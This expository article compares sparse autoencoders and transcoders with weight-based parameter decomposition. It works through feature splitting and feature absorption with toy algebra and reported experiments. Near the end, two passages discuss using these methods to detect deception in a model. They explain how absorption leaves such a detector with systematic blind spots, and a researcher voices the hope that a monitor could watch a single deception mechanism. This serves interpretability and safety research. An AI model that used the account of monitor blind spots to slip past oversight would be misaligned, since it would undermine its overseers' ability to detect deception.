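# Whether decomposing a neural network's weights avoids feature splitting and feature absorption

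## Two ways to take a network apart: activations and weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, in terms of parts small enough for a person to study. These parts are hard to find because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody chooses which numbers will store a fact about Paris or close a bracket. Most researchers look for the parts in the network's activations, the signals that pass through it as it runs, and use sparse dictionaries to break them up. A smaller group breaks up the weights, the fixed numbers that process those signals, with a method it calls parameter decomposition.

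Sparse dictionaries have two known faults. When the dictionary grows, the unit for one concept tends to split into several narrower units (feature splitting), and a general unit can fail to activate on inputs where a more specific one does (feature absorption). Proponents of parameter decomposition say that its units correspond to mechanisms in the network and so do not split in this way. Judging that claim requires some background on both methods.

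### Activations, weights and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers treated as a vector x. To compute the next activation, the network multiplies x by a weight matrix W, a grid of numbers fixed by training. Between multiplications, it applies nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Activations therefore change with the input, while the weights stay the same. In the *Paper Summary* of its latest method, the interpretability company Goodfire compares activations to a model's "thoughts" and weights to its "code".

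Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, has an attention part that moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes one token at a time. The MLP multiplies by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies by a second matrix. The neurons are the entries of the vector between these two multiplications, and they seem like the obvious parts to study.

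Individual neurons are often poor units for analyzing a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they learn little from knowing that it fired.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a small network with five input features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present together, the network stored the two most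 important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72° apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as each of its neighbours at about 0.31 of full strength. The network can tolerate this only if features rarely occur together and later steps can filter out small false signals. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition and that frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

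Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, including models in which only one neuron fires at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7, so ordinary language-model training favors the polysemantic neuron.

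### Sparse dictionaries

If concepts lie along directions that no single neuron marks out, one can try to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this by rebuilding activations from a large dictionary. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives, with the ReLU as the nonlinearity, it has two steps:

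f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation x into a much longer list f(x), most of whose entries should be zero. The second line, the decoder, adds up one direction for each nonzero entry and so produces x̂, an approximation of x. (The b terms are constant offsets.) Each entry of f(x) belongs to one latent, the unit of the dictionary. A latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which it writes into the rebuilt activation. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

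loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on firing. With more latents than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write x as a sum of dictionary directions, and the penalty selects those that use few directions. Some newer dictionaries drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents, which has much the same effect.

The analyst chooses both λ (or k), which controls how sparse the code is, and the dictionary width, which is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a layer of 512 neurons at widths from 512 to 131,072, and the activations did not determine which width to use.

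A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but a different target. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the first term of the loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². A transcoder therefore imitates a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes what is present at one point in the network. One latent in their transcoder for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, an early language model, responds most to word endings such as "kowski", "owsky" and "zyk"; it appears to detect Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison on a larger model, they found a readable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, so the change of target does not seem to make latents less readable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines a cross-layer transcoder as one that reads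 the input of one MLP and contributes to the predicted outputs of all later ones.

Recent work is less negative about neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents are close copies of single neurons, with matching encoder and decoder directions. In late layers, these copies make up roughly half of all latent activity. Neurons also score about as well as latents on interpretability when only their strongest activations are considered, but they are harder to interpret when weaker ones are included. Neurons also miss some things that latents capture. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best-matching latent and the best-matching neuron and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The latent fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the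 neuron almost never did.

Even when its latents are readable, a dictionary is a second network, with its own encoder and decoder parameters, trained to resemble the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to connect a dictionary's account to the original network's weights and nonlinearities, which do the computing. For instance, a latent gives an analyst little guidance about which weights to edit.

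### Components and subcomponents

The alternative is to split the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and splits it into parameter components, which are vectors of the same length that must add up to the original. To choose among the possible splits, the paper assumes that a network does not use every part of itself on every input. Its example is a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may sit in many neurons across several layers, but the paper supposes that a single vector in parameter space carries the fact. Removing that vector would change the output on a text about the sky but should change nothing on an unrelated text. A mechanism, in this sense, is a part of the computation that the network uses on some inputs and not on others.

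Full components are expensive, since each takes as much memory as the whole network. Later methods therefore work one matrix at a time and split it into subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix that maps an activation x to (V_c · x) U_c. It measures how much of the direction V_c is present in x and writes that amount along the direction U_c, so V_c is its read direction and U_c is its write direction. When a mechanism needs more than a rank-one matrix can do, the analyst groups several subcomponents into one component.

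A 2×2 matrix is enough to show how such a sum works, and also how much freedom it leaves. Here is one matrix split in two different ways:

```
| 2  1 |     | 2  0 |     | 0  1 |
| 1  2 |  =  | 1  0 |  +  | 0  2 |

| 2  1 |     | 1.5  1.5 |     |  0.5  -0.5 |
| 1  2 |  =  | 1.5  1.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
```

In the first split, one piece reads the direction (1, 0) and writes (2, 1), while the other reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 2). In the second split, the read directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both splits sum exactly to the matrix, so the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer one, but its inputs can. For the input (1, 0), the first split needs only one piece, because the other reads zero, while the second split needs both. For the input (1, 1), the second split needs only one piece and the first needs both. If the network only receives inputs like (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split describes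 what the matrix does using fewer pieces for each input.

One can also write the same matrix as a sum of three pieces, one more than it has rows:

```
| 2  1 |     | 1  0 |     | 0  0 |     | 1  1 |
| 1  2 |  =  | 0  0 |  +  | 0  1 |  +  | 1  1 |
```

For the inputs above, this is wasteful, because (1, 0) now needs two pieces instead of one. Extra pieces help under superposition, when the matrix handles more concepts than it has dimensions. In the pentagon example, the matrix that maps five features into two dimensions has two rows and five columns. Two rank-one pieces would be enough to rebuild it, but nearly every input would need both. If the matrix is split into five pieces, one per column, an input with a single feature present needs only one piece.

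The matrix that maps back out of the two dimensions is a harder case because its read directions overlap. The piece for an absent feature still receives 0.31 from a neighbour that is present. One can leave that piece out only because a negative offset followed by the ReLU later removes the false signal anyway. So whether an input needs a piece depends on the rest of the network as well as on the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues allow ample room for superposition, supplying about 1,600 subcomponents per matrix on average in a language model where no matrix has a rank above 768.

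### Which pieces an input needs

This requires a way to tell which subcomponents an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives each subcomponent a causal importance g, from 0 to 1, for every input. If g is 0, removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should not change the network's output, and if g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay as it is. Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so a small auxiliary network learns to predict it. In the 2025 version, each subcomponent has its own tiny predictor, which takes only the reading V_c · x as input.

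Training then puts the predictions to the test. For each subcomponent it draws a mask m at random between g and 1, and it runs the network with altered weights:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c random between 0 and 1

W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ

A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, one with g = 0.4 keeps between 40% and 100% of it, and one with g = 0 keeps anywhere from none to all of it. The reconstruction loss measures how much the output under W′ differs from the original output. For language models, this loss is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ.

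In the 2×2 example with input (1, 0), the correct result is (2, 1). Under the first split, the second piece can take any mask without changing the result. Under the second split, halving the second piece changes the result to (1.75, 1.25). If the rest of the network is sensitive to that change, the reconstruction loss rises, and the predictor learns to give the piece a higher g.

Left to itself, the reconstruction loss has a useless solution. The predictor could declare every subcomponent fully important on every input, and nothing would ever change. The minimality loss blocks this by charging for importance:

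minimality loss = Σ_c |g_c|^p, summed over all matrices, with p > 0

A faithfulness loss also keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The reconstruction and minimality losses oppose each other, and training favors subcomponents that are unnecessary for most inputs. Because the masks are random, the unneeded subcomponents must be harmless whichever of them remain, not only when all of them are removed. Proponents base their argument that weight decomposition avoids feature splitting on this ablation requirement.

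A transcoder is similar, since each of its latents also reads one direction and writes another. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) even treats the transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition. But the training requirements differ. A transcoder's latents need not add up to the weights of the layer they imitate, and ordinary transcoder training never tests what would happen if an inactive latent were partly switched on.

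### Three versions of the method

Largely the same people developed the three main methods, in less than two years. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey published attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in January 2025. APD used full parameter components. It estimated from gradients how much each one contributed to the output, kept the k with the highest scores, and trained their sum to reproduce the original output. This took a lot of compute, the estimates were often poor, and the analyst had to guess k in advance. In June 2025 Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, by then at Goodfire, replaced it with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which introduced rank-one subcomponents, learned causal importance and random masks. Both methods had been shown to work only on toy networks. Adversarial parameter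 decomposition (VPD), which a larger group around the same three researchers published in 2026, adds masks that an optimiser chooses, within the permitted range, to damage the output as much as possible. The group had found that decompositions trained only on random masks could look sound on average, even though some combinations of masks made the output worse than random guessing. VPD also penalises how often a subcomponent is used. It was the first of the three to decompose a complete language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters.

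Two offshoots have followed. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses and group everything else into one piece per matrix. Cao and colleagues, who work outside Goodfire, tie each subcomponent to a latent of an activation dictionary. That let them decompose a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger than the one used for VPD. But they left out VPD's ablation losses, which had mixed or negative effects in their tests, so their subcomponents may lack whatever protection against splitting the ablation requirement provides.

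They bring activations back in for the reason the 2×2 matrix illustrates: a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which is right. In practice, the result depends partly on the analyst's choices. For a dictionary, these are the width and the sparsity penalty. For a parameter decomposition, they are the number of subcomponents available, the weight of the minimality loss and the data used to train the decomposition. The result also depends on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski widened a transcoder from about 32,000 latents to a million, the number of latents with a close match in a second training run rose only from 9,800 to 22,000, which is 2% of the larger dictionary. Subcomponents also vary between runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey cite an average best-match similarity of about 0.5 between the subcomponents' directions in two full VPD runs on the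 same model, where 1 means identical. These results raise the question of whether the number of units, and what each of them stands for, depends on the network or on the analyst's settings.

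## How sparse dictionaries split and absorb concepts

In sparse dictionaries, the number of units depends on the analyst's settings. Bricken and colleagues first reported this effect, known as feature splitting, in 2023, when they compared their dictionaries of different widths. The narrowest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

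Of the three base64 latents, one fires mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode readable text. The evidence for the third is its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is how base64 writes six spaces in a row. The letter and digit latents also lead to different predictions. The model's tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so one digit token never directly follows another, and the digit latent gives digits a much lower score as the next token. At least some splits therefore follow distinctions that affect the network's output.

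Other concepts split too. The 512-latent dictionary had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "remainder". A wider dictionary had a latent for "the" in machine learning texts, which raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The letter P at the start of a word looked like one concept in a narrow dictionary but split into many latents for P in different contexts. Latents at one width sometimes split and then merged with parts of others at the next, so the splits did not form a neat tree.

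Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited width would return and narrower dictionaries would summarize. If so, splitting would eventually stop, and the choice of width would matter less than it seems to. Later theoretical work makes this look doubtful, at least for the standard training loss.

### Why a wider dictionary lowers the loss

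The SAE loss has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term, and splitting can reduce both. A broad latent writes the same direction every time it fires. Suppose activations for base64 letters and base64 digits have length 1 and point 20° apart. A single latent aimed halfway between them is 10° off from each, which leaves a squared error of about 0.03. Two narrower latents can match both directions exactly, with still only one firing at a time.

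A sparse dictionary can reduce the average number of latents that fire by giving a combination of concepts its own latent. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, consider two concepts, A and B, that sometimes occur together. With one latent for each, the average number firing is p_A + p_B, where p_A and p_B are the concepts' frequencies. If a third latent fires for the combination, and the first two fire only when their concept appears alone, reconstruction is as good as before but the average falls to p_A + p_B − p_AB, where p_AB is how often both occur together. If each concept appears on 10% of tokens and both appear together on 2%, the average drops from 0.20 to 0.18.

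The L1 penalty, which grows with how strongly latents fire, has the same effect. If A and B are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1, two separate latents fire with a total strength of 2, while a single latent pointing along their sum fires with a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. The single latent needs less strength whenever the two directions differ, because a straight path to a point is shorter than a bent one.

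Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, follows this reasoning to its limit. When latents are plentiful and a data point activates two of them, giving that point its own latent, pointing directly at it, lowers the loss. Repeating this step leads to an optimal dictionary with one latent per data point, except that points on the same ray from the dictionary's constant offset can share a latent, and points very close to the offset need none. The result holds for an idealised dictionary whose activations can be chosen freely for each point. A real encoder has only one layer and can't pick out every point separately, so real dictionaries should stop short of this limit, but the result still shows what the loss favours. A dictionary with one latent per data point would be a lookup table, and an analyst would learn nothing from it about how the network works.

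Ayonrinde and colleagues saw something like this when they compared dictionaries with equal reconstruction error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The widest and sparsest dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits copied from the dataset, while medium-width dictionaries had latents for pen strokes that several digits share.

Splitting can occur even when the data has an obvious number of parts. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) considers data drawn from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing at the centre of each cloud. A dictionary with 1,000 latents can achieve a lower loss however strong the sparsity penalty is, and more training data does not change this. A lower loss is therefore not evidence that the extra latents represent extra concepts.

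One might still hope that a wider dictionary would spend its new latents on concepts it had missed before. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a formula that helps to see when it would. Under simplifying assumptions (each latent serves one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space), the loss is a sum over features:

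loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i appears, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it appears. A new latent reduces the overall loss most where frequency times improvement is largest. If a concept appears on 1% of tokens and leaves an error of 0.03, as in the base64 illustration, splitting it reduces the overall loss by 0.0003. Adding a missing concept that appears on one token in 100,000 and leaves an error of 1 reduces it by only 0.00001, one-thirtieth as much.

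### The first-letter experiment

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the affected latent appears to work on most examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found it by studying the first letter of a word, a concept for which the right answer is known for every token. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, at the new word's token.

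They trained a linear probe for each letter on these activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that measures how far an activation points in one learned direction. It shows that the activations contain the information, and it provides a reference direction for a concept such as "starts with S". They then passed the same activations through dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, in widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

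Most letters had one or two latents that were obvious candidates, but no dictionary performed as well as the probes. The latents' errors depended on L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. In dictionaries with a low L0, the letter latents were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. With a high L0, they caught more words but had more false positives. The best balance was at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it varied by letter.

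In one layer-3 dictionary with 16,000 latents, for example, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of S-words detected; 1 is perfect.) But it did not fire on "short", which the model could easily spell. Latent 1085 fired instead. It responds to variants of "short", and its decoder direction contains a small amount of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does. Because latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have.

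To check that this mattered for the output, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085, the "short" latent, had by far the largest effect. The effect was no longer significant when they first subtracted the probe direction from the latent's output. The latent was therefore supplying the information that "short" starts with S.

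They turned this into a measurement with four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents. Classifiers use the best latent, then the best two, and so on, and an extra latent counts as a split of the letter concept if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. On up to 200 of these words per letter, estimate the effect of removing each latent.
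4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The first step prevents feature splitting from being counted as absorption. For example, one layer-0 dictionary had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. Using both instead of one raised F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. Both therefore count as main latents, and a word that activates either one is not counted as absorption.

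Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption also appeared in dictionaries they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B with the L1 penalty, and on Llama with TopK, which keeps only the k strongest latents. Adjusting width and sparsity reduced absorption somewhat but never eliminated it.

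These rates are probably too low. The measurement misses cases where the main latent fires weakly instead of not firing at all, and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect. The thresholds are a smaller concern because, although Chanin and colleagues chose them by inspecting examples, they judge that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well.

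### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues suspected the sparsity penalty, and they prove for a simple case that it rewards absorption. Take a parent concept f₁ and a child concept f₂, represented by perpendicular directions of length 1. The child appears only when the parent does, as "short" implies "starts with S". Two latents represent them, and a number δ from 0 to 1 sets the degree of absorption:

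latent 1 (parent): encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁

latent 2 (child): encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

At δ = 0, each latent detects and writes one concept. As δ rises, the encoder of the parent latent (latent 1) subtracts more of the child direction, so this latent fires less when the child concept is present. The child latent's decoder compensates by writing some of the parent direction.

Suppose the parent appears on 10% of tokens and the child on 2%. Each latent's activation is the ReLU of the input's overlap with its encoder direction, which gives:

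| Input | Share of tokens | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (parent alone) | 8% | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ (both) | 2% | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂ |
| neither | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, whatever δ is. The sparsity cost, which is the average total activation, does change:

cost = 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × (2 − δ) = 0.12 − 0.02δ

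The sparsity term falls from 0.12 with no absorption to 0.11 at δ = 0.5 and 0.10 at δ = 1. In general, it falls by δ times the child's frequency. Absorption doesn't worsen reconstruction, so even a tiny sparsity penalty gives full absorption the lowest total loss of these options.

The proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer as δ rises, which many SAEs forbid, but this matters little. If the direction must keep a length of 1, latent 2 has to fire at a strength of √(1 + δ²) to compensate, and the sparsity penalty at δ = 1 is 0.108 instead of 0.10, still below 0.12. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version with unit-length directions and extends the argument to TopK dictionaries. In a TopK dictionary, partial absorption has no benefit because both latents fire at any δ below 1. At δ = 1 only one fires, and the dictionary can use the free slot to represent something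 else.

The proof compares only dictionaries of this one form, so it leaves open whether a quite different pair of latents would do better still. Dorrell's analysis is more general. He derives a condition that every pair of latents must meet for a dictionary to be stable, meaning that no small change to the latents' activations would lower the loss. A pair such as "dog" and "labrador", where the second fires only when the first does, fails this condition unless their directions coincide. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a true parent and its child.

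Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He found no violations among the 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, which make about 14 million ordered pairs. The same SAE did produce violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, which it was not trained on, so the test can detect them. The test is lenient, though, because a single token on which "labrador" fires without "dog" can be enough to pass. Even so, the result fits the theory well. Many concepts imply other concepts, so it would be surprising if none of the 3,700 latents had a parent among the others unless the training had removed such pairs.

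### Toy models of the cause

Nobody knows the true features in a real network, so Chanin and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. They used four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 appeared on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents to match the number of features.

When the four features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When feature 1 could appear only together with feature 0, though still on 5% of inputs, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed correct. Because nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that the co-occurrence caused the absorption. Surplus latents and superposition can't explain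 the result, because neither was present.

Real features vary in strength, which makes absorption less complete. When both features are present, the child's latent can add only a fixed mixture of the two directions, which is wrong whenever the parent is stronger or weaker than usual. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent, feature 0, vary a little, its latent fired weakly again to correct the mixture. With both features at strength 1.0, the parent latent fired at 0.22. With the parent at 0.90 it fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire. They call this partial absorption. An analyst who treats weak activations as noise would miss the parent in all three cases.

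Perfect co-occurrence is not necessary either. In another run, feature 1 appeared with feature 0 only 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 was alone. The algebra of the proof suggests why the effect weakens. When the child appears alone, its latent still writes δ of the parent direction, which adds an error of δ². If p₁₁ is the frequency of both together, p₀₁ the frequency of the child alone and λ the strength of the penalty, the loss within that family of dictionaries is lowest at

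δ = λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁), or at 1 if this is larger than 1

For a child that appears with its parent on 1.9% of tokens and without it on 0.1%, a sparsity penalty of 0.05 gives δ = 0.48, and a penalty of 0.10 gives δ = 0.95. Exceptions to a hierarchy therefore limit absorption, but a larger sparsity penalty can override that limit.

Absorption also appeared in a toy TopK dictionary with twelve features, which has no L1 penalty. The common factor is pressure of any kind to use few latents per input.

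### How the two faults are related

Splitting occurs when a wider dictionary has room to replace a broad latent with several narrower ones. Absorption occurs when one concept implies another and the dictionary is trained to be sparse. In the toy model, it occurs even without spare latents. The latents produced by splitting can all be easy to recognise, as with the lowercase and uppercase L latents. Absorption can be harder to recognise, because the latent that absorbs "starts with S" is mostly about the word "short".

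Splitting and absorption are not independent, however. In the earlier example, the parent concept is present on 10% of tokens. After a child on 2% of tokens has absorbed it, the parent latent fires on the remaining 8%, or 80% of the parent's tokens. Suppose a wider dictionary adds latents for three more children, each on a different 2% of tokens, and they absorb the parent too. The parent latent then fires on only 20% of the parent's tokens. With a fifth such child it would never fire, and the result would be the same as splitting, with five narrow latents and no broad one. This probably explains why Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries. Dorrell goes further and describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which the parent latent survives as a category for everything the other latents don't cover.

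That seems right as a description of the loss, but splitting and absorption are still worth measuring separately when judging a method. A method could keep the number of units fixed and still have general units that fail to fire in some cases they should cover, or it could add units without limit while each one fires exactly when it should.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, for the case where one parent direction replaces the latents of its children, as when "fruit" replaces "apple", "banana" and "pear". This is close to the reverse of what happens to "short". The paper compares two ways of encoding k children that are active at once. Separate latents incur a sparsity penalty of λk and leave no error. A single parent latent incurs a penalty of only λ but leaves an error of α²k, where α measures how much each child differs from the parent. The parent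 gives a lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1.0 for two active children and 0.625 for five. A strong sparsity penalty can therefore also merge concepts, if many related ones are active together. In Pythia-160m, a small research model, Zhang and colleagues found that the directions in public dictionaries followed the predicted ordering across families of related words, including families they had held back for the test.

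### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Larger comparisons have confirmed the effect of width. SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, covers more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for every design. It also worsened absorption for every design except the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. An analyst who chose a dictionary by its reconstruction and interpretability scores would therefore usually end up with more absorption.

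Jin and colleagues used four million tokens of text to examine 4,555 pairs of latents in which one latent (the child) had absorbed part of another (the parent). The pairs came from dictionaries with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Parents were typically much more active than children. In the median pair, the parent's summed squared activation on tokens without the child was about 82 times the summed square of the child's own distinct content. This matches the toy models, where a rare concept absorbed part of a common one. They also measured absorption on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, where their proposed remedy gave the lowest absorption of the designs they compared and preserved reconstruction quality. They tested no larger models, so it is unclear how much absorption occurs in dictionaries for the biggest current models.

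First letters are an unusual concept, so absorption might be mostly a matter of spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts. It also replaces the removal experiments with a direct calculation of how much of the probe direction each latent contributes. Full absorption then requires the main latents to be inactive and another latent to supply at least 40% of that direction. Chanin and colleagues had suggested a similar change because it makes the test faster and allows it to run at any layer. But the test no longer shows whether the model's answer depends on the absorbing latent.

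### What the faults cost a detector

If a concept such as deception has split, an analyst who wants to detect it needs several latents, and may have no way to know in advance how many. But these latents tend to have similar decoder directions and recognisable meanings, which makes them easier to find. Once the analyst has found them all, the concept can be detected by checking whether any of them fires. Chanin and colleagues don't regard this sort of splitting as much of a problem, and the finer latents are more useful for some purposes, such as distinguishing a capital L from a lowercase one.

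Absorption is worse than splitting for a latent used as a detector, because the latent's own activations don't reveal what it misses. People usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. For latent 6510, those texts would all show it firing on words starting with S, and none would show that it misses "short". Finding that gap took a probe trained on labelled examples, and anyone with such examples could use the probe as the detector instead. Reliable labels are scarce for a concept like deception, which is a large part of why one would want a dictionary.

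Adding the absorbing latents to the alarm wouldn't repair it either. Latent 1085 responds to the word "short" itself, and if the concept were deception, the absorbing latents might respond to particular topics or phrases that are usually innocent. When absorption is complete and the parent never appears without the child in some context, the alarm misses the parent throughout that context. These errors are systematic, so collecting more text of the same kind won't average them out.

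The same problem affects attempts to change a model's behaviour through its latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B give the wrong first letter for a word by switching off the main latent for the true letter and switching on the main latent for a random other letter, at its usual strength. In the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this shifted the predictions substantially on average, but it changed the predicted letter completely for some words and had no effect on others. The edit worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

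## The case that parameter components escape both problems

Sparse dictionaries split and absorb concepts because doing so lowers their training loss. The group that built APD, SPD and VPD argues that splitting does not lower the loss in parameter decomposition, because the components have to rebuild an existing network. The argument draws on four ideas: the network has a limited number of weights, the components must add up to those weights, unneeded components must be removable in any combination, and every component stays within the network's own architecture. It relies mostly on the third idea, although the group's first two papers based their claim about splitting on the second.

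They object that a dictionary can include concepts that are visible in the activations but that the network doesn't use. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of all three methods, gave an example in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Pictures of cats in different positions may produce slightly different activations, and a large enough dictionary will pick up the difference even if the network treats them all simply as cats. An analyst who traces each position separately then explains the same computation twice. Braun and colleagues add that every extra latent brings extra connections to latents in other layers, so the description of even a very simple layer can keep growing.

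Sharkey applies the same reasoning to deception. A model might deceive in many situations, with activations that point in a different direction each time, so a dictionary might need many latents to cover them. If the network uses one mechanism in all these situations, a parameter decomposition could isolate it, and a monitor could watch for its use. He presents this as a hope for later versions of the method.

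### The network has a limited number of weights

A network's mechanisms all have to fit into its weights. Braun and colleagues say that a network cannot implement more mechanisms than it has parameters, based on theoretical work by two of them, Bushnaq and Mendel, on packing many small circuits into one network. They see no such limit on the number of latents in a transcoder, which imitates a layer by adding up simple latents. The layer may use quite different nonlinearities, so some error remains at any finite width, and another latent can always reduce it. Dorrell's ideal dictionary has roughly one latent per data point, so it also grows with the amount of text, while the network's weights stay the same.

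The limit is too loose to prevent splitting, though. The matrices that VPD decomposed contain about 28 million parameters, and the analysts supplied 38,912 subcomponents, about one for every 700 parameters. A method could split every mechanism into hundreds of pieces and still stay within the limit.

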